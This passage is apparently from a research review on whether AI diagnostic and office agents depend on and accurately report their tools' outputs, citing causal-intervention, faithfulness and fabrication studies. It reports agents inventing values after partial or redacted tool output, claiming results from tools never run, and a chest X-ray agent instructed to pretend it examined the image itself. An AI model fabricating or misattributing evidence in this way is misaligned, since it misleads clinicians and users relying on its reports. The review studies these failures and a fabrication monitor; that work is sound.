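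At the trajectory level, Wang and colleagues replaced every crop a model requested with a crop of the same size from a random place in the same image. They let the model continue reasoning from the replacement crops, because replaying its original reasoning would have leaked information from the real ones. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a method for auditing agents' reasoning, similarly replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and generates all later steps again.

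DeepEyes and Thyme did equally well with random crops, but for different reasons. DeepEyes called the tool about once per question, and wrong crops did not lower its accuracy. Thyme called the tool for about one question in ten, so the random crops could affect few of its answers.

The large drops for the other models partly reflect unanswered questions. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models often detected that the crop did not match their request and tried again, in many cases until they reached the limit of 12 calls without answering. Wang and colleagues scored those runs as wrong. When they forced an answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, so about 70% of its drop came from questions it had never answered. It still scored below its 84.2% with no tools, which suggests that the wrong crops did some harm beyond the loss of useful ones. Two further runs with different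 random seeds gave Qwen3-VL-8B 36.1% and 28.8% without forced answers, so the large drop was not limited to one run.

The step-level intervention isolates a single crop. Wang and colleagues stop the model after a tool call, prompt it for an answer and read the probability it gives each option. They compute a gap and compare it between a real and a random crop:

- g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)
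- visual evidence gain = g after the real crop − g after a random crop

Everything before the crop is the same in both cases, including the tool call, so the direct effect of the call (T → Y) cancels out. For DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a call with the real crop and 0.359 with a random crop, so almost nine tenths of the rise did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap rose by 0.200 with the real crop and 0.001 with a random one, so nearly all of the effect came from the crop's content.

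The researchers then sorted the runs of four models. They called a run "calibrated" if the model was unsure before its first tool call, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped calling tools in time. The calibrated share was 7.9% for DeepEyes, 20.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 24.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 45.0% for Mini-o3. These runs accounted for most of the accuracy that the tools added, but this is partly due to the definition, since a crop counts as helping only if it moves the model towards the correct option.

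Researchers could run the policy and trajectory tests on a closed diagnostic agent if they controlled what its tools returned. The step-level test also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release. For tools that return text, Wang and colleagues suggest substituting text from another part of the image. The nearest equivalent for a disease classifier would be substituting the scores from another X-ray.

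### Changed reasoning, unchanged answers

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and their own model, CodeV, on the same V* questions. They had trained CodeV with extra rewards for useful crops. For each correct answer, they first used GPT-4o to check whether at least one crop contained the object the question was about. This was true for 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers, 43% of Pixel Reasoner's and about 80% of CodeV's.

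A crop can show the right object and still have no effect on the answer, so Hou and colleagues also tried masking the crops, replacing them with random noise, replacing them with a crop from elsewhere, and removing them. The table gives the range across the four changes.

| Model | Reasoning text changed | Later tool calls changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1% | 24.1–50.8% | 8.0–9.6% |
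| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3% | 0–0.5% | 4.7–5.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 16.8–39.7% | 2.6–18.3% | 1.0–4.2% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. The evidence is good for its reasoning but much weaker for its answers, since more than 90% of them stayed the same when it lost every crop. On 191 questions, the difference between CodeV and DeepEyes was four to nine answers. The researchers found that when the crops failed, CodeV often reached the same answer another way, such as by reasoning from text alone.

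The DeepEyes results show why a relevance score can't replace an intervention. Most of DeepEyes's correct answers came with a relevant crop, but changing the crops altered only about one answer in 20.

Accuracy is a poor measure of dependence because it records only the net effect of correct answers gained and lost, and a switch from one wrong option to another doesn't register. Random crops changed 5.2% of DeepEyes' answers in this test, while in Wang and colleagues' audit they moved its accuracy by only half a point. The runs were separate, but the two figures are compatible.

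### Tasks in which a rule fixes the answer

In diagnosis, it is often unclear how much an answer should change when one piece of evidence does. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using non-medical tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a true/false checklist and then giving a score, which must equal the weighted sum of the items marked true. The researchers then edit the checklist and ask for the score again, and the rule determines what the new score should be. The other tasks are checking claims, checking statements against a table, and predicting the output of a short program from a step-by-step record of its variables.

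Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models and calculated two shares:

- self-consistency = the share of cases in which the answer follows from the model's own intermediate result
- strong consistency = the share in which that is true and the new answer also follows from the edited result

If the model used the intermediate result, the two shares would be close, but on the claim-checking task they averaged 0.72 and 0.49. The gap averaged between 18 and 23 points on three of the four tasks and was smaller on the table task. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap. On the program task, its self-consistency was 0.74 and its strong consistency only 0.16. Somov and colleagues think that capable models work out the program's output from the code itself, without using the record of variables. As in the agreement problem, the model's answers matched its stated steps because both were often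 right.

The models were also generally more likely to follow an edit that made a correct intermediate result wrong than one that corrected a wrong one. A test that only falsifies correct results could therefore make a model look more responsive to corrections than it is.

Eight of the models then took part in a version with a tool. The model passed its intermediate result to a program that applied the rule, and the program's output counted as the final answer. The gap, which had been as high as 0.63 on claim-checking, fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were two small models on the grading task, with gaps of 0.26 and 0.18. Somov and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble writing a correct tool call.

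The result suggests that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, but it doesn't show that models follow what tools return. The test checked only whether the model passed the edited result to the program, and the model had no chance to overrule the output. A diagnostic agent like MedRAX writes its diagnosis after reading the classifier's scores, so it can still ignore them.

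### When keeping the answer is sound judgement

The main objection to these tests is that an agent may be right not to change its answer. If an X-ray plainly shows pneumonia and a falsified score indicates none, a competent radiologist would overrule the score. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* gives a theoretical reason. An imaging tool computes its output from the image, so the output can't contain information about the patient that isn't in the image. A perfect reader of X-rays would therefore lose nothing by ignoring every imaging tool. Real models read images imperfectly, and tool outputs can help or hurt them.

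Even an ideal reader without the image can depend on the tool and still give the same diagnosis when the tool's output changes. In the invented pneumonia case, the classifier's positive result and the report's "absent" gave a 25% probability of pneumonia. If researchers replace the positive result with a negative one, the likelihood ratio at a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 is 0.20 / 0.80 = 1/4. The odds become 0.25 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/48, or a probability of about 2%. Pneumonia is the less likely diagnosis both times, so a test that compared only the diagnoses would miss the fall from 25% to 2%.

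Recording the agent's probability as well as its diagnosis deals with this problem, and Wang and colleagues' step-level test does this for multiple-choice answers. The test also identifies calls made when the model already strongly favored the correct option. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between the correct option and the best wrong one was already above 0.95 in 64% of calls. The crop's content added almost nothing in those calls but 0.55 on average in the rest, so the model did use the crops when it was unsure. An agent that weighs evidence sensibly should show this pattern, while one that ignores its tools should show no effect in either group.

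Withholding the image is a more direct control. MedRAX, for example, can be given only text, and then it has no X-ray to check a falsified score against. If an agent tested this way gives the same answer whatever the classifier returns, visual judgement can't be the explanation, though the symptoms or a report could be. But an agent may rely on its tools more when it can't see the image, so the result may not apply to normal use.

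Researchers can also run the agent with both the correct and the falsified output, as Roy and colleagues did. If the agent follows the correct output but resists the false one, it may be using the image to tell them apart. It may be ignoring the tool if it gives the same answers in both conditions, at least in cases where it was unsure without the tool.

The result also depends on how the tool's output is falsified. With random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* fell to 30.4%, but with plain black crops it fell only to 61.8%. In one example, the model reasonably treated the black crop as a technical fault and answered from the original image. An agent therefore has good reason to ignore blank or absurd outputs, so plausible false ones make a harder test.

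Telling a model to trust an edited intermediate result helps test whether it ignored the edit because of its own judgement. Somov and colleagues told two models that someone might have altered the intermediate result and that they should trust it over the original material. A stronger version of the instruction called the result the most reliable source, even when it contradicted common sense. Strong consistency rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B on the grading task but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on claim-checking. For Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on grading and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on claim-checking. Both models still often failed to follow the edited result when told to, so independent judgement is unlikely to explain most of their unchanged answers.

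The opposite mistake is to credit a tool with a change that would have happened anyway. Many models generate text partly at random, so an agent can give two different answers to the same request. Running the agent twice with the original output shows how often its answer changes by chance. If 6% of diagnoses change between identical runs and 9% change after a falsification, the falsified output explains only about three of the nine percentage points.

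## Do agents report accurately what their tools returned?

When a tool returns a clear measurement, strong language models report it correctly almost every time. They do much worse when a tool returns incomplete or unusable output without an error message.

### An agent that never sees the X-ray

The most detailed medical evidence comes from *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026), which describes a chest X-ray agent whose language model never receives the image. For each question, the software calls the model three times. First, the model picks which of 12 supported tasks the question concerns, such as judging whether the heart is enlarged or whether the patient breathed in fully. Next, it decides whether the user wants measurements or an annotated image. The software runs the matching tool, and in the third call the model writes a reply from the question, the conversation so far and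 the tool output.

The tools come from CheXStruct, a pipeline that *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced. To measure heart size, the tool uses a segmentation model to outline the heart and lungs, then divides the heart's greatest width by the lungs' greatest width to get the cardiothoracic ratio. For example, if the heart is 250 pixels wide and the lungs are 500, the ratio is 0.50. The tool always gives the same result for the same image. It also returns the criterion for an enlarged heart, which is a ratio of at least 0.50 if the X-ray beam entered through the patient's back, or at least 0.55 if it entered through the front.

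This design partly settles whether the agent depends on its tool. MedRAX's standard model can answer from the X-ray without using the classifier's output, but this model has no image, so any ratio it reports must either come from the tool or be made up.

The agent hides the tool's role from the user. Its standing instructions tell it to "behave as if you personally reviewed the chest X-ray image" and never to mention that the information came from somewhere else. When the agent writes that it counts nine ribs, it is reporting the tool's number and falsely claiming to have counted them itself. A clinician who knew that the segmentation model struggles with certain images would therefore have no reason to apply that knowledge. She can still ask for the annotated image, which shows the lines the program measured.

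### The benchmark and its results

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, CXReasonDial, has 1,946 dialogues about 504 X-rays, with an average of about 11 turns each (a turn is a question and its reply). Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that accepts images, wrote the questions and the reference replies from CheXStruct's results. The same model then judged the agents' replies, giving a yes or no on each measure:

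- Coverage means that the reply addresses the whole question, whether or not it is right.
- Faithfulness means that the reply reflects the CheXStruct evidence for that question.
- Hallucination means that a reply has coverage but not faithfulness. A refusal therefore doesn't count as one.

The judge also scored whether the agent had picked the right task and the right type of evidence. A turn counts as a success only if the agent passes every check that applies. The researchers ran the agent with six language models and compared it with three vision-language models that received the X-ray but no tools.

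| System | Faithful turns | Dialogues in which every turn succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 99.7% | 73.4% |
| Agent with Llama 3.3 70B | 99.3% | 65.8% |
| Agent with GPT-5 mini | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| Agent with Qwen3 32B | 97.6% | 61.1% |
| Agent with Qwen3 4B | 94.7% | 31.6% |
| Agent with Qwen3 8B | 93.7% | 21.1% |
| Pixtral-Large, no tools | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| MedGemma 27B, no tools | 53.9% | 6.1% |
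| Gemini 3 Flash, no tools | 43.1% | 8.6% |

The second column is so much lower than the first partly because small error rates add up over many turns. If each turn is faithful with probability p, independently of the others, all 11 turns are faithful with probability p^11, which is 97% for p = 0.997 but 49% for p = 0.937. So although the Qwen3 8B agent will probably answer a single question with an accurate report, a user who asks 11 questions has about an even chance of getting at least one inaccurate report.

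The stronger agents, though, fail mainly because they fetch the wrong evidence, at least in the judge's view, rather than because they misreport it. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent chose the right type of evidence in 97.6% of turns. Over 11 turns, that compounds to 77% (0.976^11), close to the 73.4% of dialogues that were fully successful in the table. When Lee and colleagues counted only coverage and faithfulness, that share rose to 90.5%, so the choice of evidence accounted for most of the failed dialogues.

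The figures for the two smallest models are inconsistent. Qwen3 8B failed on coverage in 0.4% of turns and on faithfulness in 6.3%, so at least 93% of its turns should pass on both. But the paper reports that an average of 78.1% of turns per dialogue did, and it doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3 4B has a similar gap. Averaging by dialogue rather than by turn could explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all 15 points, so the 93.7% faithfulness rate for Qwen3 8B isn't safe to rely on.

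### What a faithfulness score of 99.7% proves

The reference answers come from the same pipeline as the tool outputs, so the score measures whether an agent reports those outputs accurately, not whether they are correct. If the segmentation model draws the heart too wide and turns a true ratio of 0.48 into 0.56, an agent that reports 0.56 and an enlarged heart gets full marks, while a radiologist's hand-measured 0.48 would be scored as a hallucination.

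Lee and colleagues chose the shared source to test whether the agent selects and communicates the right evidence. They have some grounds for trusting the tools, since CheXStruct discards images that fail its quality rules and manual review supported its extraction of evidence in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. *CXReasonBench* describes that review as a check of the segmentation outlines, which is narrower than a check of agreement with a radiologist's diagnosis. The tools assess only findings that can be determined from geometry. They can't detect opacities, fluid around the lung or pneumonia, so this agent could not have helped the patient with fever and cough.

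Lee and colleagues tested a program with no language model on 100 dialogues. They told it which task and type of evidence each question concerned, and it pasted the tool's output into fixed sentences. It scored 100.0% on faithfulness and 97.4% on coverage. The failures were incomplete replies. For example, when asked whether an image was good enough to interpret, the program listed four quality measurements but gave no verdict. A language model mostly helps by interpreting the question, but it adds a small risk of garbling the answer.

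The comparison with the vision-language models is the weakest part of the evidence, because the judge graded those models against measurements they never received. In one example, the agent gives a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.42, Gemini 3 Flash without tools gives 0.40, and MedGemma gives about 0.6. Gemini's ratio differs from the tool's but still indicates a normal heart, while MedGemma wrongly reports an enlarged one. Neither the 43.1% nor the 53.9% measures how often the diagnosis was correct.

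When the researchers put correct replies to the earlier questions into the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash's faithfulness rose from 43.1% to 81.1%, still without tools. Those replies contained CheXStruct's measurements, which the model could copy. Much of its low score therefore came from not having those measurements.

A fairer test gives the same model every tool output at once and asks it to answer in a single call. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.2% this way, against 99.7% as an agent that fetches only what each question needs. Roughly 50 of the 57 points between the tool-less model and the agent therefore came from having the measurements, and 6.5 from selecting them. The split is approximate because the researchers left out requests for annotated images when they scored the tool-less models. Selection still matters over a whole dialogue. Every turn succeeded on both coverage and faithfulness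 in 90.5% of the agent's dialogues, against 65.8% when the model had everything at once, most likely because a model given the results of 12 tasks has more numbers to mix up. But selection barely improved Qwen3 8B's faithfulness (93.7%, against 93.4% without it), and Qwen3 4B had fewer fully successful dialogues with it (39.7% against 45.6%).

Gemini 3 Flash also judged replies from an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, which could have biased the scores. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, regrade 100 dialogues from each of three agents. It gave the Gemini agent 99.7%, compared with 99.8% from Gemini, so there is no sign of such bias. For Qwen3 8B, however, faithfulness fell from 97.5% to 91.7%, as the second judge found more than three times as many unfaithful turns, and fully successful dialogues fell from 42% to 31%. The strong models' near-perfect scores therefore look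 reliable, but the small models' scores depend on which model is grading.

### A second medical measurement

Other medical agents report their tools' outputs less accurately. *ECG-Agent* (Chung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of four sizes to answer questions about electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The agents call a classifier and a program that measures the intervals between parts of the heartbeat. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each reply against the tool output before it. Replies matched in 91.1% to 94.3% of cases for recordings from a single lead, such as a smartwatch makes, but only in 85.3% to 89.0% for the standard 12-lead hospital recording. Chung and colleagues suspect that the larger set of possible diagnoses in 12-lead recordings gives the model more chances to invent one. Model size made little difference, with the smallest model (1 billion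 parameters) scoring within four percentage points of the largest (32 billion).

Unlike CXReasonDial, this study also graded the replies against references from outside the agent's tools (cardiologists' diagnostic labels and another program's measurements). For 12-lead recordings, the agents scored about 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy. The two scales aren't comparable, but the middling accuracy suggests that an agent can pass on most of what its tools return and still often be wrong.

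### When a tool returns nothing usable

Lee and colleagues looked at what their agent did after fetching the wrong evidence. In one case, the user asked for a measurement and Gemini 3 Flash requested an annotated image, which contained no numbers. The reply still gave numbers and units that appeared in neither the tool output nor the conversation. In another, the user asked about the width of the central chest. Qwen3 8B wrote that the evidence it had received concerned heart size instead, then answered with unsupported thresholds. The agent has no step that checks whether the evidence is sufficient.

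With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent correctly withheld the requested conclusion on all 100 questions that its tools could not answer, such as "Does this chest X-ray show pneumonia?" It usually said that the question was outside its scope. The instructions list what is in scope, but the model is not told when a particular tool output lacks the number it needs.

Researchers outside medicine have tested this more systematically. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 office-like tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. They made one tool call fail in each run, in one of nine ways, but designed every task so that the agent could still reach the answer another way. A language model compared each final answer with the known truth. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents got the right answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result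 in 37.1%, and confidently asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17.3%.

The share of fabrications ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. General ability doesn't fully explain the range. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, 62.9% against 67.6%, but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. The kind of failure mattered more than the model, as these five of the nine show:

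| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Time-out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

To check whether the returned content caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues varied only that content and kept the point of failure fixed. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, in about 20% after an empty result and in 16.0% after a plain refusal. They seldom repeated a call to check suspicious data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

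The term "fabrication" here includes some accurate reports of incomplete tool output. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of 32,000 dollars when the real figure was 48,750. It failed to notice, or to mention, that the table might be incomplete, though in some runs the output may have contained no clue. However, when the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in text before acting, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%, so written reasoning had been preventing some of these errors.

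Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, used tools that never return a usable value, so the only right response is to report that. The questions come from 16 invented settings, one of which is medical results, where a user might ask for a patient's latest haemoglobin. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly to 14.1% of 688 questions. All but one of these replies stated a value the output couldn't support, and the other declined to give a value but gave a false reason. The rate was zero when the tool's status was "error", but 45.3% when the status was "ok" and the word "REDACTED" replaced the value. The dishonest replies include some that copied the tool's output exactly, because presenting an unreadable string as the answer counts as fabrication.

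A diagnostic agent could easily meet the same situation. If a report parser received only the first half of a radiologist's report, it would still return a well-formatted list, with pneumonia left blank and no error. On this evidence, it would be safer for the parser to crash.

An agent can also report a result without having run the tool at all. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Much of the problem came from the surrounding software, which accepted a final answer without running the tool if the model wrote the tool call and the answer in the same message. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and better software would prevent many of these cases, but someone reading only the answer would not notice them. One model scored 63.4% when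 a crude text match compared its answers with descriptions of the tasks, but 5.6% when a program checked which tools had run and what they had returned.

### What a checking step can catch

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor made of a second, stronger language model and ordinary code. After an error appears, the language model reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, the code extracts the answer's main values and flags the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. It also recalculates sums, counts and averages from the returned rows. Finally, the language model checks whether the agent has drifted to a different question. The agent may revise a flagged answer once.

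With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain probably comes from the stronger model's advice rather than from checking, since it intervened during the work as well as at the end. The monitor helped least on partial data, where agents fabricated most and the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because no error triggered it and a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

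Instructions have a similar limit. A clause telling agents never to invent a value lowered fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7% but left it at about 40% on partial data. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87% with one sentence that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering. Their wording may be better, since it gives the model an explicit alternative to answering, but their task is also easier because a redacted or garbled value is visibly unusable, while a partial table can look complete.

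The simplest of these checks would be easy to add to a diagnostic agent. Code could compare every number in the reply with the trace and flag a reply that gave 0.92 when the classifier had returned 0.72. It would miss a plausible but wrong score from the classifier, because that score does appear in the tool output.

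## How often do agents set aside tool outputs that were right?

In the study closest to the pneumonia case, a language model set aside roughly a quarter of a classifier's correct diagnoses. Other studies report rates from about 10% to just over 40%, but the settings differ too much for an average to be very meaningful.

### A blood-count classifier overruled by text

*Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses from the full blood count, a routine test of haemoglobin, white cells and related values. A classifier ranks 103 diseases based on how ten of these values change over time. Software also describes in words which of the ten values rose and which fell, compares the description with a library of 19 disease patterns drawn from clinical guidance, and retrieves the three most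 similar. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small language model, receives the classifier's top three diseases and the three patterns, so it has to reconcile a classifier's output with a text, as in the pneumonia case. It then writes a most likely diagnosis, alternatives, supporting evidence and caveats.

Of 100 test cases, 96 produced output that the software could read. Among those 96:

- the classifier's first choice was correct in 88;
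- GPT-4o-mini's first diagnosis matched the classifier's first choice in 72;
- GPT-4o-mini mentioned the true diagnosis somewhere in its answer in 69.

These totals imply that the model set aside the classifier's first choice in 19 to 24 of the 88 cases where that choice was correct, or 22% to 27%. The model mentioned the true diagnosis in only 69 cases, so it must have left it out entirely in at least 19 of the 88. The upper limit is 24 because the model disagreed with the classifier 24 times in all. The model kept the true diagnosis as an alternative in at most five of the cases where it set aside a correct first choice.

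The count depends on the matching software recognising synonyms, since a missed synonym would look like a missing diagnosis. The quality scores are consistent with the count, though. GPT-4o rated the suitability of each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and the average over the 88 cases was 4.15. If 19 answers had scored 1 and the other 69 had scored 5, the average would have been 4.14, and Feto and colleagues describe the scores as clustering at the extremes.

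The classifier's first choice was correct in 91.7% of cases, but the language model's first diagnosis was correct in at most 71.9%.

Feto and colleagues call the main failure "retrieval-over-classifier override", in which the model ranks a disease supported by the retrieved text above the classifier's correct one. The small library probably contributes a lot. It has 19 patterns for 103 diseases, so at least 84 diseases have no pattern of their own. The software always retrieves three patterns, so for a patient with one of those diseases, all three describe something else. The prompt also lets the model cite only retrieved patterns, so it can cite support for a wrong diagnosis that is in the library but not for a correct one that is missing. Still, the model's diagnosis agreed with the classifier's in three quarters of cases, many of which must have lacked a matching pattern, so poor retrieval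 doesn't always override the classifier.

The classifier was right 88 times and wrong 8 times, so the odds were 11 to 1 in its favour. By the rule from the pneumonia example, the model should let a retrieved pattern overrule the classifier only if that pattern is more than 11 times as likely to appear under the rival disease as under the classifier's choice. The pattern is unlikely to be such strong evidence, because the software selected it using a rough verbal summary of blood values that the classifier had already used in full.

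The study has serious limits as evidence about patients. The researchers had five blood profiles per disease. They calculated how the values correlate within each disease, turned the correlations into equations and simulated 30 courses of illness from each set. They trained the classifier on some of these simulated courses and tested it on others, so a "correct" answer means that it identified which set of equations had generated the data. The simulated values don't always rise and fall as they would in a real illness, so the verbal summary given to the language model contains some grounds for rejecting a correct classification. The researchers also didn't run the model without the retrieved patterns, so it is unclear whether that text led GPT-4o-mini to drop the classifier's diagnosis or whether it would have done so anyway.

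### Well-cited answers to the wrong diagnosis

The judge also scored "evidential grounding", or how well the retrieved evidence supported the answer. This score averaged 3.60 when the classifier was right and 3.63 when it was wrong, while diagnostic suitability fell from 4.15 to 3.13. Feto and colleagues conclude that citation quality and diagnostic correctness are different properties, which developers need to monitor separately.

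The conclusion is sensible, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The classifier was wrong in only eight cases, and the confidence interval for the difference in grounding runs from −0.46 to 0.42, so the comparison could have missed a real gap of almost half a point. The researchers also grouped the answers by whether the classifier was right rather than whether the final diagnosis was right. The "right" group therefore includes at least 19 answers that left out the true diagnosis. Comparing the grounding scores of those 19 with the rest would have been a more direct test.

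GPT-4o-mini cited retrieved evidence in 94 of the 96 answers and omitted the true diagnosis from 27, so at least 25 answers cited evidence but left out the true diagnosis. A clinician who checked the citations would find real patterns from respectable guidance, but nothing to show that a classifier with a good record had produced a different result.

### Correct evidence that helps, does nothing or does harm

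When an agent rejects a tool's result, it's often hard to tell whether the tool or the agent was wrong. In *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed tool errors from the comparison by using ground-truth masks, which are reference outlines of the relevant region in each image. They collected 2,494 multiple-choice questions about breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, endoscopy images of polyps and CT scans of kidneys. The model answers each question once from the image alone and once with the mask drawn on a second copy of the image.

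The table shows the effect on Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model, after the researchers trained it on questions of the same kinds. The final column is a control in which the model produced two answers without a mask and chose between them. SLAKE is an older public collection, from which the researchers took the questions that had a suitable mask.

| Questions | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong | No change in correctness | Control: became right / became wrong |
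|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 8.1% | 5.7% | 86.2% | 3.8% / 3.3% |
| Polyps | 12.5% | 6.0% | 81.5% | 6.5% / 6.0% |
| SLAKE | 6.1% | 5.5% | 88.4% | 3.8% / 3.6% |

Correct evidence mostly made no difference to whether the answer was right. Without the mask, the model got 27.5% of the polyp questions wrong. Adding the mask corrected a little under half of those errors, and about a fifth of the errors on the chest X-rays.

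The harm is smaller than it first appears. On the polyp questions, the control spoiled the same number of right answers as the mask, so chance variation could explain all of the harm there. On the other two sets, the mask spoiled about two percentage points more than the control. This modest effect suggests that accurate evidence can mislead a model.

*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* offers a way to write this down. The usable information in a set of evidence A, for a case x whose true answer is y, is

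v = log q(y | x, A) − log q(y | x)

where q is the probability the model gives to an answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 from the image alone and 0.4 once it sees the mask, then v = log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mask may be perfect, but for this model its value is negative. The measure describes what a particular model can do with the evidence, so the same mask can have a positive value for a better reader.

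How the mask is drawn also affects accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the same masks in 12 styles. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a translucent colour wash over the region.

| Style | Breast ultrasound | Chest X-ray | Polyps | Kidney CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | +0.8 | +6.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Calipers at the ends of the longest axis | −0.8 | +14.7 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
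| Enlarged crop | −4.7 | +9.7 | −7.5 | −6.0 |
| Mask alone, without the image | +0.8 | +3.3 | −1.5 | −3.7 |

No style was best throughout. The breast ultrasound figures are noisy, because the set has only 128 questions and a single answer is worth 0.8 points. The chest X-ray effects are large but odd, because the masks outline the whole lungs and it is hard to see how marking the length of the lungs would help to identify COVID-19. The colour wash may have done harm by tinting the tissue the model needed to compare, in which case almost any other style would look good by comparison.

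More accurate masks would hardly have helped. Huang and colleagues tested their complete system with ground-truth masks and with the segmentation program's masks on 1,564 questions where a ground-truth mask matched what the agent had asked for. The system was 80.8% accurate with the ground-truth masks and 80.4% accurate with the program's masks.

### What the answer critic added

In the complete system, called TUNE, the model chooses what the segmentation program should outline, then chooses a drawing style, and then answers twice, once with the evidence and once without. If the two answers differ, the same model acts as a critic and must pick one of them, because it can't write a third.

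On an earlier version of the model, adding a critic that was prompted but not trained lowered accuracy on all four new question sets, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. With the trained model, the critic raised average accuracy over four collections from 83.6% to 85.9%, with a gain of 4.5 points on polyps but only 0.5 on chest X-rays.

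The critic sometimes rejected a correct answer that came from the tool. Exactly one of the two answers was correct on 58 of the 200 polyp questions. The published accuracy figures imply that the mask-based answer was the correct one on 34 of those 58, and that the critic rejected it on 6 of the 34 (18%). The same calculation gives about 12% for the chest X-rays and 10% for SLAKE. On the other 24 polyp questions, where the mask-based answer was wrong, the critic accepted it 9 times, so it leaned towards the tool.

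Such a critic helps most when the tool is bad. When Huang and colleagues replaced the program's masks with random wrong ones, accuracy without the critic fell to 63.5%, below the 68.2% the model achieved with no tool. Adding the critic raised accuracy to 68.6%, a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 2.0 points when the model used the program's normal masks.

The critic seems to choose better when it sees the evidence as well as the two answers. On 27 polyp pairs, it chose correctly 55.6% of the time from the text of the answers alone, 63.0% when it also had the image, and 74.1% when it had the drawn mask as well. With so few pairs, the last gain is only three more correct answers.

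### A nearly perfect outline, discarded

*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) tests agents that use radiologists' viewing software to examine complete scans instead of selected images. It includes a lung cancer case in which an agent had the right result but discarded it.

The agent called VISTA3D, a program that outlines structures in CT scans, and got an outline whose centre was about 2 millimetres from the centre of the reference tumour. It then moved to a different slice and manually picked a point about 21 centimetres away, on the other side of the body. It ran VISTA3D again from that point and got an outline there. The agent reported this second outline as its evidence and placed the tumour in the right lower lobe, but the tumour was in the left upper lobe. Four of the agent's five answers about the case were wrong.

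This agent did fairly well by the criteria from the pneumonia case. It reported a real tool output accurately, and its stated location came from that output. But the agent had chosen the point that the program used to draw the second outline, so that outline couldn't confirm the choice. A clinician would have to read back through the trace to find the earlier outline.

The benchmark's developers chose this case to illustrate a type of failure and didn't count how often it happens. It can't be the usual outcome, because access to VISTA3D raised the localisation scores of all three models they tested on lung scans (from 0.21 to 0.48 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Other tools helped less. An interactive segmentation tool that needs several correct steps in a row produced small gains on some tasks and small losses on others.

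### Why a right output fails to change the answer

*X-Ragent* bluntly claims that agents ignore their tools. The studies here support at least four explanations for the problem, and each calls for a different remedy.

One reason agents set aside correct tool outputs is that the model's memory gives a different answer. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, tested this on questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, not on medical images. They had each model answer once from memory alone and once using tools alone, then showed it both answers and asked it to settle any conflict. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. It kept its answer from memory 41.9% of the time when the tool was right, and switched to the tool's answer 41.7% of the time when its memory was right.

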